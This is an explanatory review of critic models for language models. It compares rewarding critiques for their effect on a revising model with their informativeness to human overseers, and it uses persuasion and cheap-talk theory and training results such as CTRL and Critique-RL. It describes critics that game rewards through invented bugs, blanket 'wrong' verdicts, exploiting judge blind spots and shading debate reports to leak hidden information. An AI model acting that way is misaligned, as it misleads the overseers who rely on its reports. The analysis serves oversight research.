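# Feedback That Changes a Model's Behavior and Feedback That Informs a Human Overseer

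## Critics, the models that revise their work, and the people who oversee them

In research on language models, a critic is a model that reads a task and an answer to it and writes a critique: a comment in ordinary language on what is wrong with the answer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) shows a typical one. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path starts with the characters `/safedir`. OpenAI's critic, CriticGPT, highlighted that line and wrote that the check is insecure, partly because users could get around it by giving another folder a similar name. (A file in `/safedir2` would pass.)

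Critics have since come into routine use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI runs one on every internal code change, and that by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

### Two uses of a critique

A critique can go to a model or to a person. The solver, also called the actor, generator or policy, is the model that wrote the criticized answer. It reads the critique and writes a revised answer. The overseer is the person who must decide whether an answer is good, and who may use the critique to accept, reject or grade it. Because people are slow and expensive, experimenters often replace the overseer with a judge model, a language model that gives the verdict.

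A model revising its work and a person overseeing it need different things from the same comment. ezyang (2025), who reviews AI-written changes to the machine-learning library PyTorch, makes this point about comments that people write on each other's code in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*. If the only aim were to fix the faults, the reviewer could send the comments straight to the coding model. The comments go to a colleague because the colleague either did not read the code or did not agree that it was bad, and the reviewer wants to change that. Trębacz and colleagues draw a similar line between checks that run while a code-writing model is in training and reviews that people read. A training check can be over-sensitive, but a reviewer with human readers has to keep false alarms (reports of a flaw that is not there) rare, because each one takes up somebody's time and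 the readers soon stop trusting the reviewer.

Critiques were first used in this field to help the overseer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worked on scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. Language models are usually trained using people's grades of their answers, which stops working once the graders cannot tell good answers from bad ones. Saunders and colleagues proposed having a model point out flaws, assuming that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. They trained models to imitate human-written critiques of short summaries, and labelers who saw the models' critiques found more flaws than labelers who worked alone.

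The same work already used critiques to revise answers as well. In one example, the task is to summarize the setting of a story about a king named Steve, and the answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer puts the kingdom inside Minecraft. The critique both shows a person what the summary left out and gives a model what it needs to repair it. Saunders and colleagues also listed as a limitation that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

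### Rewarding a critic for its effect

Training a model to imitate human critiques requires people to write them, which is expensive. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the paper behind CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to write critiques of code. The median critique took around fifty minutes. For training, contractors rated critiques that the model had written. In most cases, the rater had just inserted a bug into the code, so they knew at least one thing a good critique should mention. This made the ratings more reliable, but every training example still required human work.

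McAleese and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn ratings into a better critic. The critic writes several critiques of the same answer, and a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that critiques like the high scorers become more probable and critiques like the low scorers less so, and the cycle repeats many times. Nobody has to write the ideal critique in advance, but someone must choose the scoring rule, and the critic will drift toward whatever scores well, regardless of why it does.

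An effect reward scores a critique by what its reader does next, regardless of whether the critique is accurate. In the most common version, the solver revises its answer, and a program checks the new answer against an answer key or a set of tests. The critic receives 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. In another version, the reader is a judge model, and the critic is rewarded when the judge's verdict agrees with the critic.

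Grading a critique directly is hard because a critique can be partly right, or right but useless. McAleese and colleagues ask whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is better than one that makes two minor quibbles and no errors. Running unit tests avoids this difficulty, and Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, give that as their reason for training a code critic, without human supervision, on whether the revised program passes its tests.

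Akyürek and colleagues had tried the idea two years earlier in *RL4F* (2023), short for reinforcement learning for feedback. Their critic had 770 million parameters, and their solver was GPT-3, which was more than 200 times larger and which they could query but not retrain. They first trained the critic to imitate existing critiques, then switched to an effect reward. GPT-3 revised its answer using the critique, and the critic's reward was the similarity between the revised answer and a reference answer. The tasks were planning everyday activities, summarizing passages and alphabetizing lists of words.

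Akyürek and colleagues judged the critiques only by the final answers, reasoning that several different critiques may lead to the same correct answer. That is sensible if the goal is better answers, but the scores cannot show how much of the improvement came from what the critiques said. One comparison, in which they gave GPT-3 the fixed sentence "Improve the answer" instead of a critique, gives some idea. On the sorting task, GPT-3 initially sorted 63.7% of lists correctly, compared with 65.9% after the fixed sentence and 66.1% after the trained critic's comments. The test set held about 1,000 lists, so the trained critic was ahead by about two lists. Correct critiques raised the figure to 75.9%, which shows that GPT-3 could use real information.

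The trained critic did better on the planning task. On a measure of word overlap with the reference plan, revisions scored 22.1 with the trained critic, 15.8 with the fixed sentence and 40.7 with human critiques. Over repeated rounds of sorting, the trained critic also produced a few more corrections, while the fixed sentence sometimes led GPT-3 to scramble lists that were already in order. So the critic learned something from training on effects, but not necessarily to describe the answer, which the reward did not require. Akyürek and colleagues note that the critic's wording could drift away from ordinary language while the final answers kept improving, although they saw little sign of this in their samples.

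### One repaired function, three critiques

A small example shows how much an effect reward can leave out. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and returns 0 if the list is empty. The solver writes:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

This code works unless someone passes it an empty list, in which case `len(numbers)` is 0 and the program crashes on a division by zero. A critic could respond with any of three critiques.

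- **The failing input:** "`average([])` divides by zero. The task asks for 0."
- **The bare instruction:** "Rewrite this with a guard at the top."
- **The invented bug:** "This gives the wrong result when the list contains negative numbers."

Given the failing input, the solver adds two lines that return 0 for an empty list. Given the bare instruction, it adds the same two lines, since an empty list is the obvious case to guard against in a function that divides by a length. Given the invented bug, it tries some negative numbers, finds nothing wrong, tries other unusual inputs, hits the crash and adds the same two lines. The three revised functions are identical and pass the same tests, and each critique earns a reward of 1.

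Xie and colleagues train the critic by scoring each critique as its reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the group holds only these three critiques, all three rewards equal the average and the critic learns nothing from the comparison. With a fourth critique, "Looks fine to me", after which the solver changes nothing and the tests fail, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The fourth critique scores −1.73 and the other three score +0.58 each, so training reinforces the invented bug with the same weight as the failing input.

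The three critiques would affect an overseer differently. With the failing input, a person can run one line of code, watch it crash, and reject the function for the right reason. They also know what to test in the next version. The bare instruction leaves them guessing whether the function is broken or the critic just prefers a different style. The invented bug is the worst of the three. An overseer who trusts the critic correctly rejects the function but comes away with a false belief about how it handles negative numbers. A careful overseer checks the claim, finds that negative numbers work, and may then accept a function that crashes.

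Scoring the critic's verdict would not separate the three critiques either. Verdict accuracy, which many papers call discriminability, is how often the critic correctly judges an answer right or wrong, and all three critiques treat a faulty function as faulty. A verdict reward would penalize a critic that attached the bare instruction to every function, good or bad, but not one that gave a false reason for a true verdict.

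*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capable solver may improve its answer without following the critique, while a valid critique may fail because the solver cannot carry it out. The paper tests this on writing tasks by changing one model at a time. When a larger critic was paired with the same solver, a judge model rated the critiques higher, but the revised answers hardly improved on average. Giving the same critiques to a larger solver improved the revisions substantially. The size of the improvement therefore depends a good deal on the solver and is a poor measure of the critique alone. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem when selecting critiques for training. Its method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique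 passes a separate check for relevance, because correctness alone can let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or not responsible for the improvement.

### Persuasion and informativeness

Persuasion here means changing a reader's verdict or action, whether or not toward the truth. Informativeness is how much a critique improves the accuracy of the reader's beliefs about the answer. If an overseer is 60% confident that a program is correct, reads a critique, and drops to 10%, the critique was persuasive whether or not the program is correct. It was informative only if the program is wrong, in which case the overseer's error fell from 60 points to 10. If the program is correct, the error rose from 40 points to 90.

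A critic rewarded for persuading its overseer may learn to do so by means other than the truth. Persuasion is still necessary, since an overseer who never changes their mind gains nothing from a critic, and a persuasive critique can be true. The failing input above would persuade almost anyone because anyone can check it. The problem arises most directly in debate, where a second model argues against the first in front of a judge, and in consultancy, where the judge hears only one side. In the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), convincing a judge model of the true solution was considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

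When a solver reads the critique, what matters is how the critique changes the answer. It can lead the solver to repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. A critic can do well on this measure without making anything clear to a person, though being clear may also help. A critique that names the failing input should work on more solvers, and on harder bugs, than one that tells the solver to look at negative numbers. Over thousands of tasks, rewarding critics for their effect on answers might therefore favor accurate critiques. How strongly it does so would depend on how much the solver needs the information.

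This matters for oversight because researchers already propose using such critics for it. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains critics with an effect reward and a reward for verdict accuracy, and presents them as promising for scalable oversight. Its metrics are the accuracy of the solver's answers and of the critic's verdicts. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic of AI-built web pages on a similar combination of rewards. The questions for oversight are whether a critic trained on its effect on a solver or a judge model also gives a person a more accurate picture of the answer, and whether a person who relies on that critic reaches the right verdict more often than they would without it.

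## What a reward for changing behavior selects: formal arguments

Asking what a critic would write if it had learned a reward perfectly helps show what that reward selects for. The answer depends on how the reward takes truth into account. Four kinds of reward matter here.

| Reward | The critic earns it when | Where truth enters | What can earn it without informing anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The revised answer is correct | the solver's revision passes the tests or matches the answer key | through the key, applied to the revision; nobody checks the critique | a vague or false critique that sets off a good revision |
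| The judge sides with the critic | the judge gives the verdict the critic argued for | only through what the judge can detect | anything that sways this judge |
| The judge's verdict is correct | the verdict matches the answer key | through the key, applied to the verdict | a false reason for a true verdict |
| A person prefers the critique | a rater ranks it above another critique | only through what the rater knows or checks | a critique that sounds right |

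Designers can compute the rewards for a correct revision and a correct verdict only on tasks where someone already knows the answer. The other two can be computed on any task, which makes them attractive for oversight. But a critic can then gain reward from whatever the judge or rater fails to notice, as when critics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* won by sheer length.

### Effect and informativeness as formulas

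Suppose a share p of the solver's first answers are right. After reading the critiques, the solver repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. The effect of the critiques is the gain in expected correctness:

effect = (1 − p) × r − p × s

Xie and colleagues use the same two probabilities, and one of their baselines shows why both matter. When the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder, with no training as a critic, criticized its own solutions to contest problems, it repaired 2.30% of all answers and spoiled 1.82%. These changes largely cancelled out, so the pass rate rose only from 7.88% to 8.36%.

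Measuring informativeness requires a way to score beliefs. Let the overseer state a probability q that the answer is right, and let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The quadratic or Brier penalty is (q − y)². An overseer who believes there is a 70% chance that the answer is right expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for saying so. Saying 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating one's true belief always gives a better expected score than stating anything else, as it does here. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) develops the general theory. Many rules that look reasonable are not strictly proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and y, the same overseer would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%,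 and so would do better by exaggerating.

The informativeness of a critique is the reader's expected gain on such a rule. Writing q₀ for the belief before reading and q₁ for the belief after, it is:

informativeness = average of (q₀ − y)² − average of (q₁ − y)²

An ideal reader knows how often the critic is right and applies the rules of probability correctly. The analysis in Frankel and Kamenica (2019), *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, implies that this reader's gain equals the average squared change in belief, so it can never be negative. An actual overseer who trusts a bad critic can end up worse off than with no critic. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats the ideal reader's gain as an upper limit, because people may misread the AI's advice or give it too much or too little weight. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same ideal reader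 as a benchmark for explanations.

Frankel and Kamenica prove that no measure of plain distance between a reader's old belief and new one equals the value of information in any decision. Measuring how far a critique moves its reader therefore cannot, in general, replace the answer key.

The formula above scores only beliefs about whether the answer is right. The same method can score beliefs about a more specific question, such as which line of a program contains the bug. A critique would then lose points for an invented bug even if its verdict were true.

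### A critic that always says "wrong"

Suppose a solver's first answers are right 70% of the time. The solver keeps any answer the critic calls right. When the critic correctly calls an answer wrong, the solver repairs it 40% of the time.

A perfect critic flags the 30% of answers that are wrong. The solver repairs 40% of those, raising accuracy from 70% to 82%. A critic that writes "this is wrong" under every answer also raises accuracy to 82%, provided the solver never spoils a right answer, so an effect reward scores the two critics equally. But the perfect critic removes the overseer's whole expected penalty of 0.21, so its informativeness is 0.21. The other critic's verdicts leave the overseer 70% confident in each answer, as before, so its informativeness is zero.

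The calculation changes if the solver sometimes gives in to false criticism. Let s be the share of right answers that it spoils when the critic calls them wrong. Always saying "wrong" then yields 82% minus 70% of s, while always saying "right" yields 70%. The two policies tie when s is 0.12 / 0.70, or about 17%. A critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones therefore does best by calling every answer wrong when s is below that level and every answer right when s is above it, so its verdict carries no information in either case.

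Most critics will know something without being sure. Suppose the critic's best estimate is that an answer has a chance w of being wrong. Calling it wrong gains 0.4 × w in expected repairs and costs s × (1 − w) in expected spoiling, so the reward favors calling it wrong whenever

w > s / (0.4 + s)

With s at 10%, this threshold is 20%, so a critic that had fully learned the reward would call an answer wrong even when it estimated a 75% chance that the answer was right. Its "wrong" would mean "worth another look", which is sensible advice for the solver but would mislead a person who took it literally. The threshold reaches 50%, where "wrong" means "more likely wrong than right", only if the solver is as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one.

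There is still an argument for effect rewards here. Whenever s is above zero, the perfect critic gets a higher reward than the one that condemns everything, because false alarms do damage that lowers the reward. The reward therefore favors accuracy, but this pressure comes from a weakness in the solver. A better solver would recheck each criticism and ignore the false ones, which would push s toward zero and remove that pressure.

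The details of the reward matter too. Xi and colleagues compare three versions.

- The simplest is the usual effect reward, which looks only at the revised answer.
- Another subtracts the correctness of the first answer. Since a critique cannot change the first answer, this does not alter which of two critiques of the same answer scores higher.
- A third version, meant to encourage correction, pays 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, and 0 if the final answer is wrong.

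Under the third version, the critic loses only 0.2 for a spoiled answer. For the solver above, always saying "wrong" would then earn more than always saying "right" until the solver spoiled about 86% of its right answers. Under the simplest version, that threshold is 17%. Xi and colleagues did observe overly aggressive critics with this reward and overly conservative ones with the other two.

Rewarding the critic for the accuracy of its own verdict, as Xi and colleagues also do, sets the threshold at 50% regardless of the solver. But a critic that approves everything is still right 70% of the time, so verdicts can be fairly accurate yet carry no information.

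### A critic that earns its reward by getting answers rejected

Suppose a critic can choose its verdict and is rewarded when a judge agrees with it. A judge who believes that 70% of answers are right will accept by default, so the critic can earn the reward every time by approving everything. A critic that instead has to argue against the answer, as one side in a debate may have to, would be rewarded whenever the judge rejects the answer.

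Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) analyzes this situation using a prosecutor who is rewarded for each conviction. With the same numbers applied here, 30 of every 100 answers are wrong, and the judge rejects an answer when the chance of error reaches 50%. The judge knows exactly how the critic behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge.

The critic's best policy is to flag all 30 wrong answers and 30 of the 70 right ones. Half of the 60 flagged answers are then wrong, which just meets the judge's threshold, so the judge rejects all 60 (ties go in the critic's favor in this model). The judge accepts the other 40, which are all right. The judge is therefore correct on 70 of the 100 answers, the same number as if it had accepted every answer without reading anything.

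This is the most rejections the critic can get from a rational judge, who rejects flagged answers only if at least half of them are wrong. There are 30 wrong answers, so the maximum is 60. A critic that flagged only the wrong answers would get 30 rejections, and the judge would be right every time. The policy that gets 60 rejections therefore receives twice the reward, even though it doesn't help the judge at all.

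The example does not depend on a gullible judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow stress that the judge knows the investigation was designed to secure convictions, yet convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent. The critiques do contain information, because an answer without a flag is certain to be right. Their informativeness on the quadratic score is 0.06 out of a possible 0.21. But the judge would have accepted the unflagged answers anyway. Frankel and Kamenica illustrate the general point with a decision that depends on whether a probability exceeds 50%, where moving someone from 49% to 90% is worth a lot but starting from 51% makes the same move worthless.

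The result depends heavily on how much proof the judge demands. If the judge rejects an answer at a 40% chance of error, the critic can flag 75 answers, 45 of which are correct. If the judge could demand a 90% chance of error instead, the critic would flag about 33 answers, about three of them correct, and the judge would be right roughly 97% of the time. So even with this reward, a demanding judge can get a fairly accurate critic.

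All this depends on what economists call commitment. The prosecutor chooses an investigation in advance, the judge sees that choice, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully, whatever it is. A trained critic meets this condition in one respect, because its weights stay fixed once training ends. An overseer can therefore run it on answers whose faults are known and measure how often it flags correct and incorrect answers. These measurements establish commitment only if the critic behaves the same way on answers that nobody can check, which are the ones that matter for oversight.

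The prosecutor's policy flags right answers at random. A critic could learn to do the same without a random number generator, by basing its false alarms on any feature unrelated to correctness. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, give the example of a school's grading policy. They find that, apart from some special cases, a school that gains from committing to a policy will prefer to give different grades to students who are alike in every relevant respect. The equivalent in a critic would be false alarms on programs with unusual formatting or variable names.

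Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built a training environment on this theory. One model tries to persuade a second, frozen model to endorse a claim drawn from human debates, and its reward depends on the second model's final position, regardless of what is true. Training raised the persuasion scores of even a small 3-billion-parameter model, and the gains carried over to other receiving models. The experiment leaves out commitment, because the persuading model sees the true state before it writes and is not bound by a rule. It is therefore closer to the situation that Crawford and Sobel studied three decades before Kamenica and Gentzkow.

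### When nothing binds the critic

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) describes a better-informed sender who reports to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. If the critic from the last example were in this position and its flags led to rejections, it would flag every answer. A flag would then carry no information, and the overseer would go back to accepting everything. Kamenica and Lin confirm this for the prosecutor example, where the only stable outcome under cheap talk is that the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. In the critic example, the overseer is again right 70% of the time, and the critic gets no rejections.

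Cheap talk conveys more information when interests conflict only partly. Crawford and Sobel show that the sender then reports, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. Suppose fault severity is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, and the overseer tries to give each fault a priority equal to its severity. The critic's reward is highest when the priority is 10 points too high, and falls equally in both directions from there. Exact reports would not last, because the critic would gain by adding 10 to each one and the overseer would learn to discount them. Even with this small bias, the most informative stable arrangement has only two messages, "minor" for faults below 30 and "serious" for faults above 30. The overseer responds with priorities of 15 and 65. For a fault of exactly 30, the critic's ideal priority is 40, which is 25 points from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages.

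Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that if a sender and receiver want the same thing, an outcome exists in which the sender reveals everything, and if their interests are exactly opposed, the sender communicates nothing useful. A critic whose reward coincides with the overseer's interest can therefore be informative without enforcement. But honesty is still only one possible outcome, because a receiver who expects noise will ignore the sender, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful.

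### Conditions under which accuracy pays

In most of the examples so far, the judge has no way to test what the critic says. This is unfair to critics, because people can often check their reports.

Suppose the judge examines every reported flaw and exposes a false alarm with probability c. The critic earns 1 for each rejection and loses k each time the judge catches it out. Flagging a right answer then earns (1 − c) − k × c on average, so it stops paying when

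k > (1 − c) / c

If the judge catches half of all false alarms, the penalty has to exceed the value of one win to deter them. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed the value of nine wins. With no penalty, a false alarm raises expected reward unless the judge catches every one. Checking therefore makes accuracy the best policy only where the checks are good or the penalties are heavy. It fails on subtle claims, where c is lowest and an overseer most needs help.

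Under a stricter rule, the judge would ignore any claim that comes without proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such verifiable disclosure to Grossman and Milgrom, who in 1981 studied senders that can withhold information but not lie. If every real bug has a failing input that anyone can run, the judge can require one before rejecting a program. The critic then wins on all 30 wrong answers and no others.

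Kamenica and Gentzkow found a gap in this defense. The prosecutor in their example still wins convictions in 60% of cases when able to hide results but not fake them, as long as the prosecutor decides what to investigate. A code critic could exploit the gap by choosing a test that every faulty program fails and that three sevenths of the sound ones fail too, perhaps because it is stricter than the task requires. The critic's reports of failed tests would all be true, but the judge would be no better off than without them. To close the gap, the judge must have a say in which tests to run.

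In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) let the person choose the checks. In their example, a conference organizer must decide whether a schedule is free of conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random, checks each against fixed records, rejects the schedule at the first failure and accepts it after enough passes. The model cannot steer the organizer away from a conflict because it does not control which requirements are picked. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever strategy the model uses.

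Their proof also accounts for human error. Suppose a faulty schedule fails one random check in ten. If the organizer makes no mistakes, the faulty schedule passes 29 checks less than 5% of the time. But if the organizer wrongly fails one sound requirement in a hundred, a sound schedule passes all 29 checks only about 75% of the time. More checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones, and a tired reviewer makes both kinds of error more often. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how often a false claim can pass a check. A schedule provides one, but it is hard to see where such a limit would come from for a critique of an essay or a research plan.

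In debate, a second model does part of the checking. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that each debater keeps zooming in on flaws in the other's argument until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to judge. The paper gives worst-case guarantees for its own protocol. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier formal analyses of debate treat the person's judgments as defining what is correct. Those proofs offer no protection if the person gets even the small final question wrong.

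Another way to reward accuracy is to tie the reward to true outcomes. If the critic in the prosecutor example is rewarded when the judge's verdict is correct, flagging exactly the 30 wrong answers raises its successes from 70 to 100, and the conflict disappears. A designer can also have the critic state a probability that the answer is right and score it with a strictly proper rule, so that the critic maximizes its expected score by reporting its honest estimate. But modifying a proper rule can easily make it improper. Forecasters often rescale their scores against a reference forecast to compare easy and hard cases, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that these rescaled scores are generally improper even if the original rule is proper.

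The limit is that someone has to know the outcome. Answer keys exist for contest problems and deliberately inserted bugs, but scalable oversight is meant for work that people cannot grade. For that work, the designer has to hope that habits learned on gradable tasks carry over.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a critic has some freedom even when its claims are true and the verdicts are correct. In the debate protocol they analyze, one model reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and the other can challenge any report. The verifier upholds a challenge only if the report is off by more than a set tolerance. A debater can therefore shade its reports within the tolerance without lowering its chance of winning. Each shaded report carries a little information about something the verifier never asked about, and the total can grow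 in proportion to the number of rounds. An ordinary critic has a similar freedom when it chooses which of several real flaws to mention, in what order and in what tone. Holland and colleagues propose a consistency check across rounds, which catches persistent shading but requires extra work from the verifier.

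## Training experiments: critics rewarded when a model's revised answer is correct

If a critic is rewarded only when the solver's revised answer is correct, the formal argument predicts that the critic will learn to judge answers only as well as is needed for that solver to revise them correctly. Several teams have trained critics this way and also recorded how often the critic's verdicts were correct. In most of their experiments, changes in the accuracy of the verdicts did not match changes in the accuracy of the revised answers.

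### A code critic trained in two stages

Xie and colleagues call their method CTRL, short for Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning. The critic and the solver both started as the same 32-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic changed during training. The training set contained 18,820 programming problems with tests. Each critique had an analysis, a list of suggestions and a final judgment of "correct" or "incorrect". After training, revision stops as soon as the critic judges a program correct.

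The first stage was supervised. The solver wrote a program, a sandbox ran it against the tests, and the result determined a hint for the critic:

- If the program passed, the hint recommended brief praise.
- If it passed some tests, the hint gave a failing input with the expected and actual outputs.
- If it crashed, the hint gave the error and the code that raised it.
- If it failed every test, the hint recommended a brief request for a fresh start.

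Xie and colleagues showed the critic the hint, told it not to mention the hint in its critique, and discarded critiques that did. They then trained the critic to write the remaining critiques from only the problem and the program. For programs that failed every test, this stage taught the critic to write something close to the bare instruction in the `average` example.

The second stage used the effect reward. For each program, the critic wrote eight critiques, and the solver revised the program once per critique. The training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares rewards within each group of critiques, as in the `average` example. Xie and colleagues had first tried PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward, but that network's predictions were too noisy to be useful.

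They tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems on which the solver alone passed 7.88% of the time. The table shows the results after one round of critique and revision, with repaired and spoiled answers given as percentages of all answers.

| Critic | Pass rate (%) | Repaired (%) | Spoiled (%) | Verdict F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 61.19 |
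| After supervised training | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 | 68.55 |
| After the effect reward | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 69.10 |

F1 measures how well a critic classifies programs, combining the share of programs it assigns to a class that belong there with the share of that class it finds. The figure here averages the F1 scores for passing and failing programs, so a critic cannot do well by giving every program the same verdict.

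Supervised training added 7.4 points to the F1 score and nothing to the pass rate. The effect reward then added 3.4 points to the pass rate and about half a point to the F1 score. Roughly 93% of the improvement in judging therefore came before the effect reward was used. The half point averages a rise from 41.26 to 45.02 in the score for one class of programs and a fall from 95.54 to 93.19 in the score for the other.

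Most of the gain in pass rate came from the solver breaking fewer correct programs. After supervised training, the critic's comments led the solver to break 38% of the programs that had been correct (3.03 out of 7.88), compared with 11% after training with the effect reward. This drop accounts for 2.2 of the 3.4 points gained, and additional repairs account for the other 1.2. The F1 scores are consistent with two explanations for the drop. The critic may have called fewer correct programs wrong but missed more bugs, or it may have raised as many false alarms as before, in a form that did the solver less harm. The second would not help an overseer, who would still be reading the false alarms.

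The critic did learn something useful about programs. Without seeing test results, the trained critic brought the solver's pass rate to 11.76%, the same as an untrained critic that could see them. Over repeated rounds, the pass rate rose to 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five, compared with 9.21% after five rounds with the untrained critic.

### What the trained critic wrote

Revisions prompted by the trained critic changed the original program more. Their similarity to the original averaged 0.313, where 1 means identical code, compared with 0.482 for revisions prompted by the untrained critic. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, 16.61% of the revised programs ran out of time, up from 10.54% of the solver's first attempts. Xie and colleagues take the larger changes as a sign that the critic is willing to recommend major restructuring. The changes are also consistent with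 a critic that has learned to ask for a new attempt, which would rarely replace a correct program when only 8% of first attempts are right.

One critique in the paper shows how a useful comment can misdescribe a program. The task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The solver counted each kind correctly and added the totals, which double-counts any substring that meets both conditions. The critique's first claim, that the program does not properly consider the overlap between the two kinds, is close to the real fault. Its second claim, that the program fails to consider every substring, is false. Its final advice is to check all substrings one by one instead, which would give the right count but more slowly.

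Like the invented bug in the `average` example, this critique would earn the full reward if the revision passed, even though it would leave a person with a false belief about the program. Another printed critique, for a task that checks whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number, correctly points out that the program also requires even numbers in the even positions, which anyone who can read the code can confirm. The same critic produced both critiques under the same reward, and a few printed samples cannot show which kind is more common.

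### Three effect rewards and their failures

Xi and colleagues examined more closely how effect rewards change a critic's judgment. They trained 3-billion-parameter critics on grade-school math word problems from GSM8K and tracked verdict accuracy separately for right and wrong first answers. They had already trained the solver to follow whatever critique it received. This should have given the effect reward its best chance of improving the critic's accuracy, because when a solver follows false criticism of a right answer, the revised answer is wrong and the critic loses the reward.

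The conservative critics, trained on the revised answer's correctness or on the change in correctness, reduced spoiling but hardly increased repairs, because they encouraged the solver to leave its answers alone. The aggressive critic, trained on the reward that favors corrections, increased repairs without reducing spoiling much.

Under all three rewards, the critic's verdicts became more accurate for one class of first answers, right or wrong, and less accurate for the other. A critic can produce this pattern just by calling answers wrong more or less often, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Xi and colleagues suggest that the rewards don't account for the critic's judgment because they are computed from the solver's answers.

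### Paying for the verdict as well

Their remedy, Critique-RL, trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 when its verdict matches the answer key and 0 when it does not, and the solver's revision plays no part. In the second, the reward has two terms:

reward = (1 if the revised answer is correct) + β × (1 if the verdict is correct)

A penalty also discourages the critic from drifting far from its first-stage behavior.

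For the solver in the previous section that repairs 40% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, the effect reward alone favored calling an answer wrong above a 20% chance of error. With the second term, the threshold becomes

(0.1 + β) / (0.5 + 2β)

Xi and colleagues give β as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, which puts the threshold at 33% and 43% respectively. Both thresholds are closer to 50%, where the critic's "wrong" would mean "more likely wrong than right", but still below it.

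A comparison of CTRL and Critique-RL used MATH, a set of competition math problems, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model for both solver and critic. The solver alone was right 45.74% of the time. With CTRL, the critic judged answers correctly 71.42% of the time, and the solver's accuracy after revision was 53.86%. With Critique-RL, the figures were 85.20% and 58.40%.

Moving from CTRL to Critique-RL would help an overseer proportionally more than it helped the solver. Suppose each critic is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones, and an ideal reader sees only its verdict. On the quadratic score, the verdict's informativeness would almost triple, from about 0.045 with CTRL to 0.123 with Critique-RL, out of a possible 0.248. The solver's improvement over working alone grew by about half, from 8.1 to 12.7 points.

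Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model show what each part of the training contributed. The table's second test set, AQuA, contains multiple-choice algebra questions. All figures are percentages.

| Training | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdict | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reward only | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Verdict reward, then effect reward only | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
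| Verdict reward, then both | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| Both from the start | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |

On MATH, a second stage with the effect reward alone raised accuracy after revision by 1.4 points and lowered verdict accuracy by one point. On AQuA, it lowered both. Verdict accuracy fell 6.6 points, to slightly below that of a critic with no reinforcement learning (62.0%). The AQuA test has only 254 questions, so accuracy after revision fell by about three questions, but verdict accuracy fell by about 17. The second stage also removed the penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic, so the missing verdict reward may not explain the whole loss.

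When the second stage rewarded both, every figure rose. So rewarding a critic for its effect on the revised answer need not damage its judgment, as long as another part of the reward protects that judgment.

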